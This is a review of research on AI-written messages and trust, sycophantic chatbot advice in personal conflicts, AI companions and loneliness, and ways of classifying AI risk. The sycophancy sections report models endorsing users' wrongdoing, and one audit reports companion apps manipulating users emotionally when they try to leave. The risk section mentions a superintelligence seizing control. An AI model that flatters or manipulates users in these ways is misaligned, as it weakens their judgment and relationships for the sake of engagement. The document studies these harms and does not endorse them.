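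The third experiment, with 208 participants, is better evidence that suspicion lowers trust. It used 15 profiles that earlier readers had thought sounded like AI and 15 that sounded human. Among participants who believed the hosts had written everything, the AI-sounding profiles scored slightly higher (71.1 against 69.3). When the researchers labelled them as AI-generated, they scored about 2.5 points lower than the others. One participant called using a generated profile "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

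In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied actual use of AI by having 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text message. They randomly decided who could use "smart replies", short ready-made answers suggested by Google's software, which made up about 14% of the messages sent. Participants didn't know whether their partner had this option. The researchers estimated the effect of using smart replies by comparing the ratings of partners who had the option with those of partners who didn't. Partners who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative, and people felt closer to them.

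Suspected use was linked to the opposite result. The more people thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated the partner and the less close they felt, regardless of actual use. Their guesses were poor, as actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in them. The link between suspicion and lower ratings is a correlation, so some people may have suspected smart replies because their partner seemed dull or unfriendly. The conversations lasted only about seven minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone discovers that a close friend has been using AI for months.

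### The disclosure dilemma

Disclosing AI use, which might be expected to reduce suspicion, can make people less trusted. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this for people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors, on tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 participants took part in 13 experiments and consistently trusted people less when they admitted using AI. Softer wording didn't help. Schilke and Reimann think the admission makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with what others consider proper.

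But *The transparency dilemma* also reports that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Suppose admitting it lowers trust by 10 points and being found out lowers it by 25. Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%. The chance is probably much lower for a private message, given how poorly Hohenstein's participants judged whether their partners were using AI.

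People who hide their use of AI also make it harder for readers to trust that others wrote unaided. If 50 of 100 letter-writers use AI and all of them admit it, readers can be sure that people wrote the other 50 letters unaided. If only ten admit it, 40 of the 90 unmarked letters involve AI, and readers have reason to doubt all 90. A rule requiring disclosure could solve this problem only if people obeyed it, and they have a reason not to, because those who admit using AI are penalised for it.

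Newer studies support the basic finding but suggest that the penalty varies. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) finds that readers treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, which fits the example of the apology. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites five earlier studies in which disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust, but concludes from its own experiment that not every disclosure does so. About two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures. A bare label can mislead readers about how much AI contributed. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had written them entirely.

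### Whether the penalty will fade

Jakesch's first experiment gives some reason to expect the penalty to fade as AI use becomes normal, because participants who believed that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts as much as the other group did. That belief also didn't stop them from using the wording to tell hosts apart. Five of the profiles had scored well in earlier research and five badly, and the two sets averaged 75 and 58 in this experiment, with almost no difference between the groups. But the penalty appeared when human and AI writing were mixed, and people will continue to meet that mixture for as long as some prefer to write for themselves.

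Hancock and colleagues point out that people widely accept autocorrect and machine translation. Acceptance also depends on the kind of message. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. The penalty might therefore persist for letters of condolence long after it disappears for job applications.

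Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people with a favourable view of technology. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade over time. People who use AI themselves may still not tolerate others using it. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, a 2023 paper, traces people's worries to a gap between how they expect to use the technology and how they expect others to use it.

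Even if the penalty fades, trust may not have recovered. Readers might have accepted AI help, or they might have stopped treating written messages as evidence of how someone feels. In the second case, they would probably rely more on things that still take effort, such as visits or long phone calls. The loss would be small for friends who live in the same town but larger for people who can keep in touch only in writing.

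### AI as an adviser in personal conflicts

AI can also affect a relationship without writing any messages, because people ask chatbots for advice about their quarrels. The advice may be sycophantic, meaning it flatters the user or agrees too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model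 called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were about 1.5 to 2.7 times as large in the experiments with imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

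Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to seek such advice again. They also considered it as objective as the critical advice, so many may not have noticed the flattery. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had written the same words. Those told it came from AI trusted the source less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

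The size of the harm is less certain, because Cheng's experiments had no neutral adviser. Part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In this study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that sycophantic advice may do less harm, compared with balanced advice, than Cheng's figures imply. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always harmful, for example if the user is being bullied.

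Repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot may make people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. At the end, those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of seven, against 5.7 for those with a neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was related to how understood participants felt. Those in the sycophantic group felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

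Companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots less agreeable if users prefer agreeable ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot without labels, 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. But a simple instruction can reduce sycophancy. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

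### How AI could help people get along

Many people communicate badly for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Someone writing in a second language may seem curt, and someone with autism may find it hard to judge how a message will sound. Machine translation lets people who share no language talk to each other. In a large experiment on an online labour market, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that software that improved jobseekers' CVs raised their chance of being hired by about 8%. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, so better wording need not hide a lack of ability.

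AI suggestions can also make a conversation calmer or more hostile. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues found that negative suggested replies led to more negative conversations than positive ones did. Google's usual cheerful suggestions made no clear difference compared with having none. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control for online chats and offered some of them more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. The partners of those who received suggestions reported better conversations, although opinions on gun control hardly changed.

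In an experiment described in *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, people whose conversations had failed tended to put some of the blame on the AI that had helped with the messages. Blaming the AI could protect a friendship after a clumsy message, but it could also give people an excuse for things they meant to say.

Using AI to rehearse a difficult conversation avoids the question of authorship, because people then speak for themselves. In a 2024 trial by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, 40 people either practised conflicts with an AI or studied the same principles from lecture material. In a disagreement with a real person afterwards, those who had practised used about twice as many cooperative strategies as the others. The trial was small, and the other person in the disagreement was working for the researchers. One advantage of rehearsal is that the AI has to disagree with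 its user to play an annoyed colleague realistically.

### From single messages to social trust

These experiments measure trust in a particular sender or adviser, while social trust is a belief about most people. Trust in some senders can fall without lowering the average. In Jakesch's third experiment, labelling lowered ratings of hosts with AI-sounding profiles by about 2.4 points, but hosts with human-sounding profiles were rated about two points higher than in the group that saw no labels and suspected nothing. The average rating barely moved, from 70.2 to 70.0. It fell noticeably, to 67.8, only among participants who had to judge whether AI had written each profile before rating the host, and that drop could be due to chance.

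Most experiments also leave out what people already know about each other. Strangers have much less evidence than old friends do beyond the wording of a message, so any effect on social trust should appear first where strangers deal with each other mainly in writing, as in online markets, dating and job applications.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted people in general, but only to see whether this predicted their ratings of the hosts. To test whether AI writing tools reduce social trust, researchers could give the tools to some online communities and not others, then ask members a year later whether most people can be trusted. They would have to compare whole communities rather than users with non-users, because members who never used the tools might still become suspicious of the messages they received.

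## AI companions and human relationships

An AI companion is any chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if its makers designed it for something else. Some researchers fear displacement, in which people spend time with an AI system or rely on it emotionally instead of turning to each other. If this became common, fewer people would have friends and relatives to support them in hard times.

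### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many people have AI companions depend heavily on what counts as use.

| Kind of use | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used an AI companion | Americans aged 13–17 | 72% |
| Use one at least a few times a month | Americans aged 13–17 | 52% |
| Use one daily | Americans aged 13–17 | 13% |
| Use one for emotional or mental-health support | Americans aged 13–17 | 12% |
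| Used a chatbot socially in the past four months | Adults in four English-speaking countries | 26–30% |
| Have ever used an AI made to simulate a romantic partner | Americans | about 20% |

The teenage figures come from a survey of 1,060 people that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, ran in April and May 2025. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises the results. Fewer than one in five of the teenagers who had tried a companion used one every day. The adult range comes from a year-long study that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, and includes people who asked a chatbot for advice on a life decision, which many wouldn't call companionship. The figure for romantic AI, from The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), includes anyone who tried it once out of curiosity.

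Intimate use seems to be much rarer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of 331 who were still using chatbots after about a year, 42% described them as supportive companions and 3.6% as romantic or intimate partners. Participants answered in a few keywords, so some may have left things out. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere found in 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, though with hundreds of millions of users this is still many conversations.

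Many users are neither teenagers nor single. The 1,182 adults in Zhang's first survey had a median age of 27, and 59% were in a relationship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially. Their average age was 38, and they spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with their companion, although the hours varied so widely that a minority probably accounted for much of the total. Three-quarters named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated app. Counts of companion-app users, such as Character.AI's 28 million, therefore miss most people who use AI this way.

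People can also come to use chatbots for companionship without intending to. In Zhang's study, those who used chatbots most intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, whatever their original purpose. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see it much as they saw their own companions.

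### How companions could displace people

AI companions could damage social life only if they satisfied some of the need that makes people seek each other out. Using them would also have to reduce the time or effort users give other people, or make users less skilled or less patient with other people. Finally, the loss would have to be large and common enough to affect people other than the users.

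AI companions seem to meet a social need for some people. De Freitas describes a survey in which users of Replika, an app built for companionship, felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. But people who dislike Replika stop using it, so a survey of current users can show how strong the bond can become but not how often it forms among people who try the app.

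It is less clear what people give up to spend time with AI companions. The 5.5 hours a week in Sahandi and Banks's sample is about 47 minutes a day. Americans spend about 35 minutes a day on socialising as their main activity and more than two and a half hours watching television. Companion use could therefore replace much of the time someone spends socialising or only some of the time they spend watching television.

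An audit of five major AI companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye, for example by having the companion protest that it existed only for the user. These tactics made people stay longer. De Freitas argues that the tactics exploit the urge to look after others as well as the wish for comfort. A user who directs that care towards a chatbot may have less left for people, and he thinks adolescents and bereaved older people may be especially vulnerable. He offers this as a prediction for others to test.

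Companions could also change what users expect from people because, unlike friends, they are always available and rarely ask for anything difficult. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that design could make this worse, but they do not test the idea. A companion might act jealously and discourage its user from seeing friends, or the relationship might have no natural end. The best evidence so far is the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a flattering chatbot left users slightly less satisfied with their social lives but did not reduce the time they spent with people.

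Other uses of AI companions may interfere with ordinary life more than romance does. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, used software to analyse 8,207 interactions with AI companions described on Reddit. Signs of disruption, such as damaged relationships or neglected goals, were more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic ones. People who post about their companions are not typical users, and the software inferred the signs from their stories, so these figures are more useful for suggesting questions to study than for measuring harm.

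### Experiments lasting days or weeks

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a short time. In experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing. The main reason was that people felt heard. Participants who talked to a companion every day for a week felt relief each time, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

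A longer trial found no lasting benefit from a chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports an experiment with 296 students in their first semester at university, when many are lonely. For two weeks, one group texted a fellow student they didn't know, and another texted "Sam", a chatbot that Li and her colleagues had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. A third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's own account, says that the chatbot did no better than the journal, although it improved students' mood.

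Sam showed more empathy than the human partners. But students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people also need the chance to give support. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can become a friend or pass on an invitation to a party, so this was a demanding comparison for a chatbot. Most participants had also not been very lonely to begin with.

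In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

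In the Replika trial, Replika users wanted someone to talk to more than the word-game players did after one week and again after two, scoring about 1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. This counts against the idea that companions satisfy people's desire for company, though the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported bigger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, but they scored no differently on the separate measure of social health. The same pattern appeared more weakly among people who attributed human qualities to the word games, so part of it may reflect how people answer questionnaires.

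Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger trial, reported in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones. Participants who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much they used it, so the random assignment does not show that heavy use caused these problems. The trial also had no group without AI, as De Freitas points out, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

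### Surveys lasting a year

Heavy users of AI companions might be lonelier only because lonely people are more likely to become heavy users, which researchers call selection. If 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users, then 63% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 22% of everyone else, even if the chatbot has no effect. If the chatbot ended loneliness for a fifth of the lonely heavy users, about 51% of heavy users would still be lonely. A survey taken at a single point in time could therefore make a chatbot that reduces loneliness appear to increase it.

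In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, which suggests that loneliness may lead to chatbot use. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later, so the influence may run both ways.

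The second link appeared when Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months. That is plausible, but a single question is also less reliable, and researchers who explore many possible links will find some by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

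Something else could also cause both changes, such as an illness that keeps a person at home. The surveys covered major events, including moves and breakups, but these did not predict a later rise in chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain both changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested displacement more directly. An average of a year after their first survey, 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users completed another and also reported how much time they spent with other people in person. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being passed through time with others. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation more time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives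 a very small loss in well-being through reduced contact, about 0.02 standard deviations.

Lower in-person contact explains less than a third of the link between companion use and lower well-being, according to estimates by Zhang and colleagues. After they took contact into account, more intensive use was still associated with well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. They nevertheless treat contact as the main explanation because the remaining link was not statistically significant. That link could be due to chance, but the lack of significance doesn't show that it is absent, and 0.06 is still the best estimate.

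A bigger problem is that the researchers measured contact with other people only in the second survey. The heavier users may have had few people around them from the start, in which case the chatbot didn't replace anyone. To show that chatbots displace human contact, researchers would have to see contact fall after chatbot use rose. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who had been happier or had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't fully make up for the missing answers.

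### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because some measured momentary loneliness and others measured lasting loneliness. De Freitas's experiments measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li's students answered standard questions about loneliness the day after the two weeks ended. Sam's users did feel better after chatting, so the two sets of results are compatible. Similarly, Sahandi and Banks found that users with closer bonds to their companions felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but differed only slightly in general loneliness.

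The amount of use also matters. Experiments give good evidence about light use, because researchers can ask volunteers to chat for ten minutes a day. Few would assign someone to three hours, so most evidence about heavy use comes from people who chose it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, suggests that results depend on whether people use them for tasks or emotional support, and on how vulnerable the users are.

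It is still unclear who benefits most from AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turned to companions for emotional support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) says the study sampled more than 1,000 Character.AI users. However, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study in Japan that linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. Neither study assigned isolated people to use a companion, so differences in who chose to use one could explain part of both results.

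Perhaps the most important difference between the studies is what they compared the companion with. Suppose an hour with a companion lowers someone's loneliness by two points and an hour with a friend lowers it by five. The companion hour leaves the user two points better off if they would otherwise have been alone, but three points worse off if they would have seen the friend. On average, the user gains as long as fewer than two in five companion hours replace hours with friends. A company that shows its product is better than nothing and a critic who shows it is worse than a friend can both be right. To settle their dispute, they would need to know how often companions replace time alone and how often they replace time with friends.

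### The case for benefit

Companions have the most to offer people who have nobody to talk to, such as a widower who can't leave his flat or a teenager who is afraid to tell anyone about being gay. For them, the experiments that compared a companion with doing nothing are more relevant than the ones that compared it with a new classmate. Dunn, whose results are among the least favourable to chatbots, compares them in the same article to potato chips, which a starving person should eat if nothing else is available.

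Some evidence also suggests benefits beyond passing comfort. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to keep them from suicide. These are self-reports, and nobody can check what would have happened without the app, but even a few such cases would matter a great deal. De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which students given a companion designed for well-being felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students given nothing. If this result holds up, companions can strengthen people's connections to others as well as weaken them.

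Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* describes five studies with 1,447 British and American participants. Users who found their companion attentive and non-judgmental had a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem, which in turn were associated with less loneliness. These associations don't establish the causal claim in the title, since lonelier people might find a chatbot less attentive. Varqa Shamsi Bahar, who led the research, recommends companions for temporary loneliness, such as after a move, but says they should not become a long-term substitute for people.

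Chatbots may also help people have conversations they have been avoiding. In a 2026 experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. In the Common Sense survey, 18% of teenagers said they used companions to practise social interaction.

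A better test of whether AI companions help isolated people would randomly offer each participant an AI companion, regular calls from a volunteer, or a place on a waiting list. It would need to last long enough to show whether those with an AI companion became less likely to accept invitations. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent.

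### From individual users to a society

Even if AI companions make some users spend less time with other people, the effect on a country's average social time could be small. If 5% of adults each gave up ten minutes a day with others, the average would fall by only half a minute a day. The loss would be serious if it fell on the same few people year after year, but the average would not show this.

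The loss also affects people who never use a companion, because an hour that two friends don't spend together is lost to both. If 10% of people cut their time with others by 20%, their own loss would lower the national average by 2%. The loss to the people they saw less would lower it by almost another 2%, unless those people found other company. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they raise the possibility under the phrase "chatting alone", after Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000), which argued that taking part in social life sustains networks and trust.

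Social trust might be less affected than this comparison suggests, because it is trust in strangers. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot instead of their spouse loses time with a person they already know well. Leaving a choir or a football club is closer to what Putnam had in mind, because it means losing regular contact with people outside one's own circle. Surveys that record only total hours with other people don't distinguish between these losses.

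Most of the national trends that could show people growing apart began before modern chatbots. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl analysed recordings of more than 2,000 people's daily lives and estimated that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% in all. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie found that Americans' time with friends fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 in 2019. The American fertility rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to 1.6 in 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so a continued decline at the same pace would not show whether AI had any effect.

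Births and marriages will also respond slowly. The 13-year-olds in the 2025 survey will turn 30 in about 2042. If AI companions keep some of them from dating, marriage records may not show it for more than a decade. By then housing costs, schooling and other conditions will have changed too, which would make the effect of companions hard to isolate. Friendship surveys could show a change sooner, but researchers would have to tell respondents not to count chatbots as friends.

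Time-use diaries, in which people record what they did and with whom, are probably the quickest guide. They would usually show someone talking to an AI companion as alone and using a phone or computer, so they would need a separate category for it. The surveys would also need to be very large. If daily social time varies between people with a standard deviation of 80 minutes, two yearly surveys of 8,000 people each could reliably detect only changes of at least about three and a half minutes, seven times the half-minute fall in the example above.

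None of the experiments and surveys described here tracked births, marriages or numbers of friends. To link changes in these to AI companions, researchers would need to study places or groups that gained or lost access to companions for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Character.AI created one such group in November 2025, when it stopped allowing people under 18 to have open-ended chats with its characters. Comparing users just below and just above that age could show whether those who lost access spent more time with friends. But many would have switched to another chatbot, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

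Companies can also take a companion away from all its users at once. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts written after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI moved users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes brought complaints, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if they had lost someone. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more. People seldom lose all their human friends on the same day, but if many relied mainly on a few companies' chatbots for support, a single outage could remove much of that support, perhaps during a disaster, when they needed it most. So far this is an inference from online communities' reactions to two product updates, and few people seem to depend on companions that heavily.

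## Sudden disruption and structural change

An outage can cut people off from their AI companions in minutes, while a decline in friendship may take decades to show up in surveys. Writers on AI often divide such dangers into near-term disruption and long-run structural change, but their criteria differ. Some divide them by speed, and others by cause, severity or whether a society could recover.

### Accident, misuse and structure

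By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone it affects.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a better-intentioned user or a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, it was misuse or an accident. In a structural case, the risk would stay about the same, because others in the same situation face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their example is Europe's railways in 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise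 quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still dispute how much they contributed.

Many events have more than one kind of cause. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit at the time. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

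This division classifies risks by their cause, so a structural risk can do harm quickly or slowly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of a structural risk is that AI could make states doubt that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If that doubt led to war, the war might last only an hour and involve no AI.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks by where the chain of causes begins. Some begin with existing pressures, such as a commercial race that leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others begin with the technology, as when social media algorithms change what people want to watch. Kilian puts feedback loops in a separate group because they can drive escalation, for example when distrust leads states to build autonomous weapons, which deepen the distrust.

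Almost any harm fits somewhere in this scheme. Kilian admits that looking for the first cause is a chicken-and-egg problem, and cites researchers who think most AI risks are structural. A label this broad does little to help a government decide what to do first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about changing one person's behaviour is narrower and more useful, even though real cases usually mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

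### Decisive, accumulative, acute and chronic

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks into decisive and accumulative risks. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The two types are equally severe and irreversible, but they differ in how many causes they have and how long they take to build up. The final collapse could be fast in both.

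The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for "a single decisive event" (quoted in Kasirzadeh). But in *The Precipice* (2020) he also says slow changes can be risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe themselves. He borrowed the idea from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for many diseases. His main example is war between great powers.

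Ord distinguishes a harm from the factors that make it more likely, and either can develop quickly or slowly. For example, if the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over some period is 4%, but would be 3% if leaders had no reason to fear for the safety of their hidden nuclear forces, that fear accounts for one percentage point of the risk. Short decision times might account for the same percentage point if a catastrophe requires both factors, so analysts can't simply add their contributions together.

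The British government separates risks mainly by the response they need. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term challenges, including AI and disinformation, that erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. It says chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely and more serious, which is close to Ord's idea.

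The same subject can belong on both the acute and the chronic risk lists. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer in February that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had complained that one edition left AI out of its acute risks, although AI could also worsen accidents and cyberattacks. In July the government added interference in the democratic process to the register, according to Defence Online (2026), while disinformation in general is on the chronic list.

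A threshold for severity can also include an assumption about speed. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI, define a global catastrophe as one event, or several directly connected ones, that kills at least a million people in several regions within minutes to several years. A change that caused 100,000 extra deaths a year for 20 years would kill two million people and fall outside the definition. The time limit makes sense for their subject, war, but it would exclude most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulation.

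"Near-term" describes when a change begins, "sudden" describes how fast it unfolds, and "structural" describes why it happens, so a risk can be both near-term and structural. For example, governments are already spending on AI because they fear that a rival will overtake them. A sudden shock may be far off, as in Pimpale's argument about a disarming nuclear strike, which concerns the mid-2030s.

A single event can also cause both sudden disruption and structural change. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, because AI's effects would spread through society in uncertain and complex ways. It warns that comparing AI to an instant catastrophe encourages all-or-nothing thinking. The analogy reasonably describes how harm might spread, but it doesn't show how much harm AI is doing. One of the article's examples is disinformation that sows distrust,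 but the experimental evidence for that effect is mixed.

### Four questions about four dangers

These divisions give little information about how a particular danger would unfold or who could stop it. None of these authors makes the comparison below. Its rows are ordered roughly from the fastest start to the slowest.

| | How fast does it begin? | Does it persist when the cause is removed? | Can one actor stop it? | What would reveal it? |
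|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear false alarm** | Minutes | No, unless someone has already launched | Often, if an officer or leader waits | A second sensor, or no explosions |
| **Viral fake** | Hours | Partly, since some people keep the false belief | Only partly, because copies spread | The original footage, or a fact-check |
| **Loss of confidence in hidden forces** | Usually years | Probably, since new weapons and alert levels remain | No, because each side reacts to the other | Changes in patrols, spending and alert levels |
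| **Displacement by companions** | Months for a person, years for a country | Unknown | Each user can stop, but not for others | Time-use diaries, or studies of people who lose access |

A false alarm of nuclear attack can do no lasting harm or cause the worst harm of the four, depending on a decision that may take ten minutes. Stanislav Petrov stopped one alarm from escalating in 1983, but that didn't give his successors more time to judge the next one. If warning systems produced three serious false alarms a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 9%. That long-term risk is structural, even though each alarm is a sudden event.

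Doubts about whether nuclear forces can stay hidden have lasting effects, because a state that has built 300 extra warheads out of fear is unlikely to scrap them when the fear proves groundless. These doubts can also arise suddenly. A government that gave its rival an accurate map of the rival's submarine patrols from the previous month could do as much damage in an afternoon as years of slowly growing doubt.

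Investigators can examine a false alarm or a fake as a single event, but to study slower changes, researchers need measurements from before the change began. They already have too few of these measurements for AI companions, because time-use diaries don't count chatbot use separately.

### Jobs as a hard case

Job losses are hard to classify as either sudden disruption or structural change. A company can dismiss people in a day, but an occupation usually takes years to shrink. The cause is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because one employer that refused to automate would barely change the total number of jobs lost and might lose business to competitors that automated.

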